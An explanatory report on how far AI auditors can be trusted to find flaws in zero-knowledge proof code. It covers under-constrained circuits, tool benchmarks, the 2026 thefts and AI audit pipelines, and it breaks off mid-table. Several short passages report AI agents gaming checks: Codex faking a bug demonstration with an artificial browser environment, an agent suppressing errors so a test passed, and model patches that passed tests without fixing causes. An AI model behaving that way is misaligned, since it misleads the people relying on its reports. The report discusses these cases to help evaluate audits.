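# How far AI auditors can be trusted to verify high-assurance cryptographic code

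## What cryptographic proof code must guarantee

A zero-knowledge proof is a short cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it can hide the data behind the statement. One program, the prover, makes the proof, and another, the verifier, checks it. The statement is usually that a particular program, run on a particular input, gave a particular output. The check takes milliseconds even when the computation took hours, so someone who can't repeat the computation, or isn't allowed to see the data, can still rely on the result. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and over roughly the last decade engineers have used it in private payments, identity checks and blockchains. Many deployed systems are still called zero-knowledge even though they hide nothing and only need the proof to be short.

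The code behind these proofs must meet an unusually strict standard of correctness because a forgery leaves little evidence. In *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out that a forger leaves only a proof that the verifier has already accepted as valid. They give the example of a 2018 flaw in the original proof system of Zcash, a privacy-preserving digital currency. Before an upgrade removed the flaw, an attacker could have created unlimited amounts of the hidden currency.

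Security firms review cryptographic proof code by hand, and AI auditors now work alongside them. An AI auditor is one or more language models set up to search code for security flaws and report them. In *SoK* (the field's abbreviation for a survey of existing knowledge), Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) questioned 48 practitioners and found that 83% of the human auditors and 85% of the developers already used interactive language models, though only 12 of the 48 were auditors. How far an AI auditor's findings can be trusted depends on what the code must guarantee and how little ordinary tests reveal about it.

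### From a computation to constraints

A proof system works on polynomial equations over a finite field, which here means whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime p, so developers must rewrite a program as a set of these equations. Each equation is called a constraint, and the whole set is called a circuit. The prover supplies values that satisfy the constraints. These values, called the witness, include the private inputs and all the intermediate results. The prover turns the witness into a proof that every constraint holds, and the verifier checks that proof without seeing the witness.

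The rewriting is awkward because field arithmetic offers little beyond addition and multiplication. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of checking that x is not zero, which takes one line in an ordinary language. In a circuit, the prover can supply an extra value H, supposedly 1/x, and the constraint x·H = 1 checks it. Zero has no inverse, so no H satisfies the constraint if x is zero. Typically, as here, the prover does the hard part of the work and the constraints have to reject any false values it supplies.

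Soundness means that a verifier does not accept proofs of false statements, except with negligible probability. Completeness means that it accepts honestly made proofs of true statements. Zero knowledge is a separate guarantee that the proof reveals nothing about the witness. An under-constrained circuit can break soundness because it lacks a needed constraint and so accepts values an honest run would never produce. An over-constrained circuit can break completeness because it rejects values from honest runs, which users tend to notice when valid proofs fail. Soundness failures are more dangerous and, on the published record, more common, making up 124 of the 141 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected.

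### Hand-written circuits and zkVMs

Developers can write the circuit by hand, usually in a specialised language such as Circom. They must then write both code that computes each value and constraints that check it, and keep the two consistent. Newcomers easily confuse them. A line that assigns the correct value to a variable runs on the prover's machine, where a dishonest prover can replace it, so only the constraints restrict which values the prover can use.

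The alternative is a zkVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran correctly. The developer writes the program in a language such as Rust and compiles it to a standard set of machine instructions, most often one called RISC-V. The circuit now describes a processor instead of one application, and the same circuit serves every program. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, divide the process into four stages:

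1. Preprocessing compiles the program and sets up the cryptography.
2. Execution runs the program and records a trace, a log of every step.
3. Proof generation turns the trace, which forms the witness, into a proof.
4. Verification checks the proof.

An attacker can alter anything that happens before verification, because it happens on the prover's side. Soundness therefore has to rest on the constraints, the underlying proof system and the verifier, as Kolozyan and colleagues set out, and not on the software that runs the program or fills in the witness. Completeness depends on far more code, because an honest prover's software must also work correctly.

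A zkVM lets developers avoid writing a new circuit for each application, but many applications then depend on one very large circuit. Wen and colleagues put the size of a production system at hundreds of thousands of equations. Much of that size comes from using field arithmetic to reproduce the behavior of a 32-bit processor (overflow, negative numbers, operations on single bits), and each time this is done, the constraints can fail to match what the instruction is supposed to do.

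### A range check with one constraint missing

Suppose a prover must show that a number x is below 4. A field has no built-in notion of "below", so the circuit asks for x in binary, with two digits b0 and b1:

x = b0 + 2·b1

b0(b0 − 1) = 0

b1(b1 − 1) = 0

In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. The constraints therefore force b0 and b1 each to be 0 or 1, so x can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

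Without the constraint on b1, the values b0 = 0 and b1 = 5 satisfy the remaining constraints, since 0 + 2·5 = 10, and the verifier accepts a proof that 10 is below 4. A prover can do the same for any x by setting b0 = 0 and b1 = x/2, because every number in the field can be halved. The circuit therefore no longer proves anything about x.

A developer who tests this circuit will see nothing wrong. The honest prover's software takes the two lowest binary digits of x, and the proof succeeds for x from 0 to 3, as it should. A careful developer will also try x = 10, and the proof will be rejected as expected, because 10 is 1010 in binary and its two lowest digits give 2 instead of 10.

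| x | Prover | b0, b1 | All three constraints | Constraint on b1 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | honest | 1, 1 | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | honest | 0, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| 10 | dishonest | 0, 5 | rejects | accepts |

Testing every possible x would find no difference between the two circuits, because the honest software always sets b1 to 0 or 1. Wen and colleagues write that a missing constraint "shows nothing" when an honest program runs. They describe a known flaw of the same kind in OpenVM, a zkVM. Its circuit split a 12-bit number into two pieces but did not check that the upper piece was within its proper range, so a dishonest prover could substitute a different number and prove an execution that never took place.

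Counting solutions exposes the defect that running the program does not. With all three constraints in place, each x from 0 to 3 has exactly one witness and every other x has none. Without the constraint on b1, every x in the field has two. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) bases its definition of a correct zkVM on such a count. For a deterministic program and a fixed input, let S be the set of execution traces that satisfy the constraints. The constraints are complete for that input if |S| ≥ 1, sound if |S| ≤ 1, and correct only if |S| = 1. Blank padding rows can make one execution look like two, so the paper's method removes such duplicates before counting. *zkFuzz* (2025) similarly allows a second witness in hand-written circuits if it differs only in its intermediate values and leads to the same output, since it doesn't help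 a forger. The extra witness for x = 3 in the toy circuit is harmless for this reason, but x = 10 should have no witness at all.

Anyone testing for soundness therefore has to act as a dishonest prover. Hochrainer and colleagues disturbed the prover's execution and checked whether the unmodified verifier still accepted the proof. They found that RISC Zero, a zkVM already in production, would accept 0 as the remainder of 7 divided by 5 because a constraint was missing. Earlier audits had not caught the flaw. The developers rated it critical, paid a $50,000 bounty and patched it. But this kind of tester has to choose which wrong values to try, and a zkVM's witness can hold millions of values, so blind changes have almost no chance of hitting the right one.

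### Fiat–Shamir and lookups

Many proof systems are first designed as interactive protocols. The prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover must give an answer that fits both. This works only if the prover fixes its values before it learns the challenge. A proof that anyone can check later can't rely on a live exchange, so most modern systems, as Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) note, use the Fiat–Shamir transformation: the prover derives each challenge by hashing the public parameters, the statement and all its own messages up to that point, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Changing an earlier message therefore changes the challenge, but the prover can choose anything left out of the hash after seeing the challenge. If the missing item is the public statement, a malicious prover can alter what the proof claims to prove, as Nguyen, Ho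 and Biryukov explain. In *Short Paper*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov report a subtler case from a 2023 audit of the verifier for Linea, a blockchain network. The code hashed the statement properly but left two of the prover's messages out of its final challenge, which was enough to let proofs of false statements pass. Work on the circuit could not have prevented this, because the flaw lay outside it. The maintainers fixed the flaw the following month.

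Lookup arguments let a prover show that certain witness values all appear in a given table. In *SoK*, Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues list range checks, comparisons and floating-point arithmetic among the operations that lookups make more efficient to prove. In the toy example, a single lookup in the table {0, 1, 2, 3} could replace all three equations. zkVMs check each type of instruction in a separate table and also use lookups to connect these tables. If the main table records that adding 3 and 1 gave 4, a lookup requires the row (3, 1, 4) to appear in the addition table, where a constraint enforces a + b = c. If that lookup is too weak, a wrong sum can pass even though each table looks reasonable alone. Lookups simplify individual constraints, but Kolozyan and colleagues observe that they shift some of the burden to establishing that the tables are well formed and that the lookup's own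 cryptography is sound.

### Formal verification and what it leaves to trust

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that code, or a model of it, meets a written specification. For the toy circuit, the theorem is that for all b0 and b1 in the field, if the three constraints hold, then x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its proof is the short argument about products given above. The theorem assumes nothing about where b0 and b1 came from, so it covers both honest and dishonest provers. Without the constraint on b1, the theorem is false, and anyone trying to prove it would get stuck at b1. For a zkVM, the corresponding theorem is that every witness satisfying the constraints matches an execution that the instruction set allows.

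The best-known formally verified software is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a machine's hardware. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. They point out that a proof can rule out bugs, while testing can only find them. They have recorded no functional defects in the verified code since completing the proof in 2009.

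Every such guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. The official US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, is broader and includes all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's proofs take on trust, including about 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors, some 1,200 lines of startup code, the hardware, and the program that checks the proof. The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code trusted without them.

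The wording of the theorem is also part of what must be trusted, as Kolozyan and colleagues point out for zkVM proofs. For example, someone could prove that b0 is always 0 or 1 in the broken toy circuit. A proof checker would correctly accept this proof, even though x could still be anything.

### Showing a flaw and showing that none exists

An auditor can say "here is a flaw" or "there are no flaws", and the evidence needed for the two is very different.

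An auditor can show that the toy circuit is flawed by giving the values x = 10, b0 = 0, b1 = 5. Anyone can do the arithmetic and confirm that the circuit accepts a false statement, regardless of how reliable the auditor is or how it found the values. Until someone does, the report is only a candidate finding, meaning a suspected flaw that nobody has confirmed, and large numbers of bad ones take up reviewers' time. Chaliasos and colleagues caution that many published flaws came without a working demonstration, which leaves some doubt about whether an attacker could have used them.

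The claim "there are no flaws" covers everything a dishonest prover might do. Even in the toy circuit, if the field has a 256-bit prime, the two digits can take roughly 2^512 combinations of values, far more than any list of failed attempts could cover. Proving the claim requires an argument about all the values at once, such as the theorem above. Takahashi and colleagues automate a limited form of this argument. Their tool divides the possible witnesses into regions and rules out those that cannot contain a solution. When it succeeds, it produces either a concrete counterexample or a certificate that no violation exists for a bounded range of inputs. The certificate covers only the constraints, not mistakes in the compiler, the verifier's code or the cryptographic protocol. On five real zkVMs, the tool found 11 previously unknown flaws, none of which a state-of-the-art fuzzer (a program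 that tries large numbers of generated inputs) had detected.

An AI auditor that reports no flaws has not produced a theorem or certificate showing that the code is correct. How far its clean report can be trusted depends on its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, which is hard to measure on code whose flaws nobody has fully listed. Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is easier to measure because people can check each report. AI auditors need testing on both measures, and a good record of finding flaws does not by itself make a clean report trustworthy.

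## What human auditors and conventional tools have found

There is no public measurement of how many flaws human auditors miss in cryptographic proof code. The baseline for AI auditors is an uneven mix of a few collections of published flaws, one systematic test of automated tools, a survey of practitioners and, since February 2026, a few thefts.

### Collections of published flaws

0xPARC, an applied cryptography research group, keeps a public tracker that groups known flaws by recurring pattern. Its entries explain each flaw and its fix, and usually credit the person or firm that identified it. zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge systems, runs a collection called zkbugs, which held 89 flaws when its website launched. Each entry gives a description, a root cause and possible mitigations. For 22 of the 89, the firm also wrote scripts that reproduce the flaw from start to finish,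 so anyone can confirm it and toolmakers can test their tools on it. For the other 67, readers have to rely on the original report.

The 2024 study by Chaliasos and colleagues is broader, covering 141 flaws from 2018 to 2024 drawn from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. From the audit reports, the researchers took only critical and high-impact flaws. They classified each flaw by the layer of the system it sat in, its root cause and the guarantee it broke. They also recorded whether it came from an audit, a disclosure or a tracker, but this is weak evidence of how it was found, since an auditor may find a flaw by reading the code, fuzzing it or failing to prove a theorem about it. Neither they nor zkSecurity list the method of discovery among the details they record, so these collections can't show how much human auditors find without tools.

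Of the 141 flaws, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the backend (the code that makes and checks proofs), 13 in the integration layer (the application that calls the verifier and acts on its result) and 6 in the frontend (the compiler that turns source code into constraints). Audits found 86 of the circuit flaws but only 7 of the backend flaws and none of the frontend flaws, which all came from bug trackers. This may partly reflect which code clients pay auditors to read.

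Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 left the circuit under-constrained. The most common root cause, with 34 cases, was mistranslating ordinary program logic into constraints. Developers have to rebuild features such as "if" and fractions, and sometimes miss a corner case. In 25 cases a reusable circuit didn't constrain its inputs, often because its author expected the calling code to do so. In 9 cases developers reused a circuit unsafely, either because they expected it to constrain its inputs or because it was built for a different setting. Another 8 flaws came from numbers wrapping around in the finite field, and 4 came from bad design, such as keeping a value private that should have been public.

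A further 14 were values that the code assigned but never constrained. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a 2019 example from circomlib, a shared library of Circom components. One line used the operator that only assigns a value instead of the one that also constrains it, which could have let an attacker drain Tornado Cash, a private payment service. According to Rekt's *Default Settings*, an anonymous account of cryptocurrency security failures, Tornado Cash's team found the flaw and exploited it on their own contract before anyone else could.

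Backend flaws are rarer in the collections, but one of them can undermine every application that uses the proof system. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits published a family of Fiat–Shamir mistakes it called "Frozen Heart". Chaliasos and colleagues attribute these mistakes to incomplete descriptions in the original papers on the affected proof systems. Rekt reports that two researchers at the security firm OtterSec later found the same kind of mistake in six zkVMs. Each fix needed only a line or two of code, but to find the mistake the researchers had to follow the whole verification process and ask which values a prover could still choose after seeing the challenge. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes another backend flaw, in the proof library of the Dusk payment network. The verifier did not check four of the prover's commitments, so a dishonest prover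 could have created the network's currency from nothing.

### Six automated tools on 70 known flaws

The July 2026 study by Kolozyan and colleagues gives the best evidence on conventional tools. They added 41 severe Circom flaws from audit reports and public disclosures to the 29 in the 2024 dataset. They then ran all six open-source Circom tools that work without human interaction, with a limit of ten minutes per run. None of the tools was a language model.

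The researchers tested each tool on the flaws in two settings. In the first, they extracted the vulnerable circuit and put it in a minimal wrapper. In the second, they ran the tool on the project's original code, which was possible for only 56 of the 70 flaws because the code for the other 14 no longer compiled. A flaw counted as detected if at least one tool reported it.

| Root cause | Isolated circuit | Whole project |
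|---|---|---|
| Missing input constraints | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Wrong translation of logic into constraints | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a circuit | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Assigned but unconstrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Field arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification wrongly implemented | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
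| All | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 11 of 56 (19.6%) |

(The paper's text puts the whole-project rate for assigned-but-unconstrained flaws at 20%, but only 2 of 5 fits the total of 11.)

The drop from 45.7% to 19.6% somewhat overstates the effect of project size, because the two percentages cover different sets of flaws. Of the 56 flaws that compiled both ways, the tools found 20 (36%) in isolated code and 11 (20%) in the whole project. Five of those 11 were found only in the whole project, so isolating the code doesn't always help. The whole-project figure still better reflects practice, since nobody can isolate a vulnerable circuit without already knowing roughly where the flaw is.

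These are also combined scores for six tools. Civer, which uses an automated solver to prove properties of the constraints, found 20 flaws in isolated circuits but crashed or reported an error on 26 and ran out of time on 14. Circomspect, which looks for suspicious patterns in the source code, found one flaw and never ran out of time.

Most tools for Circom look for nondeterminism, which means that the constraints allow more than one output for the same input. This catches many under-constrained circuits without a specification of what the circuit should do, but many of the bugs the tools miss cause no nondeterminism. Suppose the developer of the earlier range check had used three binary digits instead of two, and had properly constrained each to be 0 or 1. Every x from 0 to 7 would have exactly one witness, so a tool would find no nondeterminism, yet the verifier would accept a proof that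 7 is below 4. A tool could detect the mistake only if it were given the intended limit of 4. Detecting a design flaw often requires this kind of information, and the tools found none of the six.

Some tools let a user specify what the circuit should do, but Kolozyan and colleagues left those modes out because they need manual work. A skilled auditor using the same tools might therefore do better than the table suggests. The study gives a rough figure for recall on known Circom flaws but none for precision, because it didn't measure false positives. It is unclear how many false alarms an auditor would have to read, though the researchers remark that Circomspect and another tool, Ecne, were much noisier than the rest.

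### What practitioners find hard

Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed 48 practitioners after contacting 200 people, mostly through personal channels. Twelve of the 48 were auditors, of whom half had one or two years' experience with zero-knowledge proofs and none had six or more, so the percentages for auditors are rough.

Reading the code by hand remains the main method, which 79% of developers and 83% of auditors reported using. Many auditors also use AI tools (67%) and in-house tools (58%). Interactive language models are widely used too, so a recent "human" audit has probably had some help from a model, which makes it harder to compare human and AI auditors. As of mid-2026, respondents thought language models were useful for confirming a suspected flaw and reviewing ordinary application code, but weak at discovering flaws in circuits and proof systems. They expected this to change, and more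 than 80% of both developers and auditors thought that AI auditing would outperform three-quarters of security researchers within three years.

The survey also asked which classes of flaw are hard to find by hand and which ones existing tools, including language models, cover adequately.

| Class of flaw | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
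| Proof-system flaws | 60% | 15% |
| Constraints that don't match the intended behavior | 53% | 30% |
| Arithmetic errors | 44% | 78% |
| Fiat–Shamir errors | 44% | 25% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
| System integration | 26% | 5% |

The survey's 70% for under-constrained circuits looks optimistic compared with the tool test, in which six tools together missed more than half of the flaws even in isolated circuits. Some of the difference may come from language models, which the survey included and the test did not. Proof-system flaws have the widest gap between difficulty and coverage. An AI auditor that reliably found them would add more than one that only matched existing tools on missing constraints.

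System integration flaws rank last in both columns. Few practitioners consider them hard to find, and almost none think that tools cover them. People therefore have to look for them, and whether they do depends on the audit's scope.

### Flaws missing from the records

The tool test included only flaws that people had already found and published. The original finders therefore score 100% by construction, and an AI auditor can at best match them. The test can show that an AI auditor does worse than those finders or better than the six tools, but not that it finds flaws people overlook.

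The collections don't include flaws that audits missed and nobody has since found. Chaliasos and colleagues read 107 audit reports, of which 75 described flaws specific to proof systems and 32 described only other kinds of problem. Nobody knows in how many of those 32 cases the proof code was sound. A missed flaw becomes known only when a later search finds it, as happened with the RISC Zero remainder flaw, which earlier audits had not caught, and the Orchard flaw in Zcash, which stayed hidden for years.

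Chaliasos and colleagues concede that their reliance on public reports may also tilt the sample towards flaws that people commonly detect. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* (2026) contends that publicly known flaws are mostly simple, while those its staff find in paid audits are "deeper, harder to spot". It adds that, as of May 2026, human auditors were still the ones finding the million-dollar flaws. The firm is well placed to know, after more than 100 such audits, but it sells both those audits and an AI auditor called zkao, and its staff helped write both the 2024 and the 2026 study. Outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the private reports. If the claim is right, an AI auditor that scores well on public flaws has been tested mostly on simple ones.

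A narrower problem is that nearly all the tools work on Circom, and the 2026 test used only Circom code. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents also worked on zkVM implementations, and the test provides little evidence of how well conventional tools perform on those.

### The first thefts

A theft can reveal a bug that auditors missed. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on these proof systems, though forged proofs leave little trace. The first known attack came in February 2026, when someone took all 2.9 ETH (about $5,000) from a pool run by Veil, a small privacy service.

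zkSecurity explains that Veil failed because of how its developers deployed it. Veil used Groth16, a proof system that needs a two-phase setup. In the second phase, participants contribute random numbers for the particular circuit, and these replace a placeholder in the verifier's key. Because Veil's developers skipped that phase, two values in the key that had to be independent were identical, and the verifier accepted forged proofs.

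Within days, the same omission turned up in Foom, a lottery application that held far more money. White-hat hackers (people who attack a system to protect it) moved about $1.5 million out before a thief could take it. Rekt counts the episode as a $2.26 million loss, but zkSecurity, which had an employee leading part of the operation, calls it a rescue. Rekt also reports that whoever took Veil's money later returned it.

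Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil, but according to Rekt the verifier was out of scope. zkSecurity acknowledged that one of its own clients could have had the same problem, since audits often exclude deployment, and said it would insist on reviewing deployment from then on. The check is trivial and only requires comparing two values in a public key. At zkSecurity's request, the security firm Dedaub scanned a number of blockchains for verifiers with the same fault and found none that held significant funds. Finishing the setup would have fixed this fault, but it would not make such a deployment safe today. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, Ethereum Foundation researchers have since warned that BN254, the elliptic curve on which both systems' cryptography relied, "should now be treated as insecure".

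The first million-dollar thefts followed in June 2026, from two retired products of Aztec, a developer of privacy systems for the Ethereum blockchain. On 14 June an attacker took about $2.15 million from Aztec Connect. *~$5.98M Lost* (2026), by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, traces the theft to a mismatch between the proof and the contract that paid out money. The circuit enforced the correct number of transactions in each batch but did not include that number in the public statement it proved. The contract read the number from accompanying data that the proof did not cover, so the circuit and the contract could process different sets of transactions. BlockSec classes this as an inconsistency between two pieces of code, not as a weakness in the cryptography. An auditor who read only one of the two could easily have missed it.

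A few days later, an older Aztec contract lost about $2.2 million. This time the flaw was a missing constraint in the circuit, a kind of bug common in the collections. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) explains that the circuit used a fingerprint of the ledger twice, to check that the user's funds existed and to match the contract's own records, but did not require the two fingerprints to be equal.

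Aztec Labs, the company behind both products, could not intervene in either theft. It told The Defiant that it could do nothing about the first (*Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown*). After the second, it said that it held no administrative keys to the system, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026). Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* reports that the company had given up its last control over the old contracts in April 2024, after reminding users for a year to withdraw their money.

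Aztec's developers had deleted the faulty circuit from their source code years before the second theft, but the verifier on the blockchain still had the circuit's key and kept accepting its proofs. A human or language model auditing only the current source code would not have seen the circuit.

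## How an AI auditor gets from code to a confirmed finding

Published AI audits mostly follow the same four stages. A model reads the code and proposes candidate findings, a filter discards the weak ones, a demonstration tests the rest, and people decide what to report. Models have made the first stage easy, so how far anyone can trust a finding now depends mainly on the other three.

### Reading the code

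The model receives source code and instructions, and sometimes specialists' notes on common errors in that kind of program. It returns a list of candidate findings, each usually with a location, an explanation and a severity rating. Anthropic contrasts this with fuzzing, saying that its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for mistakes similar to ones developers had already fixed elsewhere, or worked out from the code's logic which input would cause trouble.

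Language models and fuzzers find partly different flaws. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß thinks this way of counting understates the overlap. It was roughly 60% in separate experiments, which still leaves many flaws that only one of the tools could find.

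A model fails to find flaws by reading code when it misunderstands the rule the code should follow. The Decoder describes tests that Vidoc, an AI security vendor, ran on two cryptography libraries. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each caught a flaw in Botan's certificate checks in all three runs. With wolfSSL, both models found the right part of the code but misread the cryptographic rule that applied. The flaw may also lie outside what people give the model to read, as it did with Veil's unfinished key and Aztec's deleted circuit.

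### Filtering out weak candidates

The filter shortens the list of candidates. It is often a second model, or the same model told to find fault with its first answer. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) describes a Cloudflare pipeline that uses this kind of adversarial review to cut false alarms. Anthropic's commercial product, Claude Code Security, also double-checks its own findings, according to Fortune (2026), and leaves developers to approve every fix. In a July 2026 audit of Bron Labs' bron-crypto library, zkSecurity had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws while OpenAI's Codex 5.3 checked them, then swapped the roles.

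A filter can both let false alarms through and throw out real flaws. Discarded flaws are hard to notice because people normally see only the candidates that survive. Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In Vidoc's wolfSSL test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both misread the rule, so neither would have been much use as a check on the other.

### Confirming a finding by running it

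For each remaining candidate flaw, the auditor next tries to write a proof of concept, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. How strongly this program confirms the flaw depends on whether a machine can recognise the failure.

An AI auditor can usually confirm a memory error by running the program. For example, no program should ever write past the end of its allotted memory, so a standard checking tool can halt any program that does and report the error without knowing what the program is for. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls rules like this universal properties and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as that each voter may vote only once. An AI auditor looking for memory errors can try thousands of inputs overnight and keep the ones that make the program crash.

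A soundness flaw gives no such warning, because the verifier accepts a forged proof just as it accepts an honest one. In the toy range check, only someone who knows the limit was 4 can tell that 10 should have failed.

To confirm a soundness flaw, the auditor has to forge a proof of a statement that people can independently recognise as false, and show that the unmodified verifier accepts the proof. In the RISC Zero case, the false statement was that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. The auditor may change the prover's software freely, but the verifier, including its settings and key, has to be the one people use, or its acceptance isn't evidence of a flaw in the deployed system. Running the complete verifier also tests the auditor's reasoning, because a constraint that looks missing from one table of a zkVM may be in another, in which case the verifier rejects the forgery.

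Part of this can be automated for circuits. *zkCraft* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, accepts a counterexample only if its values satisfy the original constraints but produce a different public output from the honest program's. A language model suggests which changes to try, but an algebraic check determines whether they work, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the model. But the check treats the honest program's output as correct, so it would miss the range check with three binary digits instead of two.

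Demonstrations can also mislead. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named one and produced a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Tests can also hide real bugs. Anthropic describes an agent whose test passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed any errors. When the agent noticed and removed this code, the test failed and exposed a real bug. A reviewer therefore has to check that a demonstration runs the real code and that it would fail if the flaw weren't there.

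### Triage and disclosure

People then decide whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, how serious it is and whether someone has already reported it. They send a private report to the maintainers and normally wait for a fix before publishing. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS · cloudflare/circl* documents a flaw that its model found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library. Anthropic reported the flaw on 16 April 2026, and Cloudflare acknowledged it the same day. The patch came out on 21 June, and Anthropic published the details on 17 August.

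The people who receive a report can wrongly dismiss it. Botanica's *CVE-2025-8556* (2025) describes how its staff found several flaws in CIRCL and reported them through Cloudflare's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They got a "lukewarm and laconic response" from the triage team, and the company acknowledged and fixed the flaws only after they contacted it directly. That was in 2025, before AI reports became common, and the added reports can only make such mistakes more likely.

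The repair also needs checking, because a patch that stops the demonstration from working may not have removed the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. Their patches often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

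### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

A logic bug breaks a rule specific to the program, called an invariant, and often causes no crash. Most soundness flaws are logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs (an "oracle" is an automatic check that an output is wrong). The researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. In one setting the model had to infer the broken rule from the source code, and in the other the researchers supplied it.

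| Approach | What the model does | Found, rule withheld | Found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | Reads the code and tests its own suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | Argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and looks for where the argument breaks | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | Helps a fuzzer generate inputs | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | Directs an engine that treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a rule | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

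Anthropic's researchers point out that language models are good at working out what a piece of code is for and what rules it should obey. That explains why reading did well. Much of the difficulty was in knowing the rule. Supplying it nearly doubled the score for code review and raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. Fuzzers and symbolic engines are built to search through inputs, and without the rule they couldn't recognise a wrong output. But they did badly even with the rule supplied. The symbolic execution row suggests that the engine hindered the model, because the model had already found 13 bugs by reading and the engine could confirm only two of them.

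Fuzzing can still find flaws in cryptographic proof code. zkVMs have a clear general rule that the verifier must reject executions that never happened, and the fuzzer that found the RISC Zero flaw checked for violations of that rule. Hand-written circuits are closer to the programs in Anthropic's test, because often nobody has written down what they should enforce. The ranking may also change as models improve. In Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model mostly did worse at writing software when told to use a particular testing technique, while the newer GPT-6 Astra used such techniques more effectively. Anthropic's comparison also didn't cover tools that auditors build over months for a single target. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits, which sells audits, had AI agents spend six months building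 analysis tools and a formal model for the Miden zkVM before the code review began.

The researchers' grading method limits what the scores mean for a real audit. They counted a bug as found if an input from the model made the patched and unpatched versions of the program give different results. The equivalent for a proof system would be a forged proof that the old verifier accepts and the repaired one rejects. This kind of test is useful for testing auditors on known flaws, but it can't confirm new ones because no patched version exists yet. The model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs, and one hit was enough, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning.

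Of the 21 bugs, nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. None was in cryptographic code. All were public, so they could have been in the models' training data. To gauge this, the researchers questioned each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Memorization probably doesn't explain the gap between the four approaches, since the same model carried out all of them. It also can't explain the undisclosed bugs the team found in separate testing of macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux component that checks small programs before the kernel runs them, and Caliptra, an open-source design for security hardware.

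Newer models did much better. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic, which sells all three models, chose the bugs and marked the answers.

### zkSecurity's audit of CIRCL

*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports an audit of CIRCL by zkSecurity, which sells zkao. The firm first scanned several open-source projects with language models, using a simple prompt in one configuration and written guidance from its experts in the other. It then ran zkao on the important projects where the models had found real vulnerabilities. Staff validated each candidate finding before reporting it. They confirmed seven flaws in CIRCL, all of which Cloudflare has fixed.

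| What was wrong | Found by | AI severity | Cloudflare severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA code rounded large numbers | Opus 4.6 with guidance | Critical | Low |
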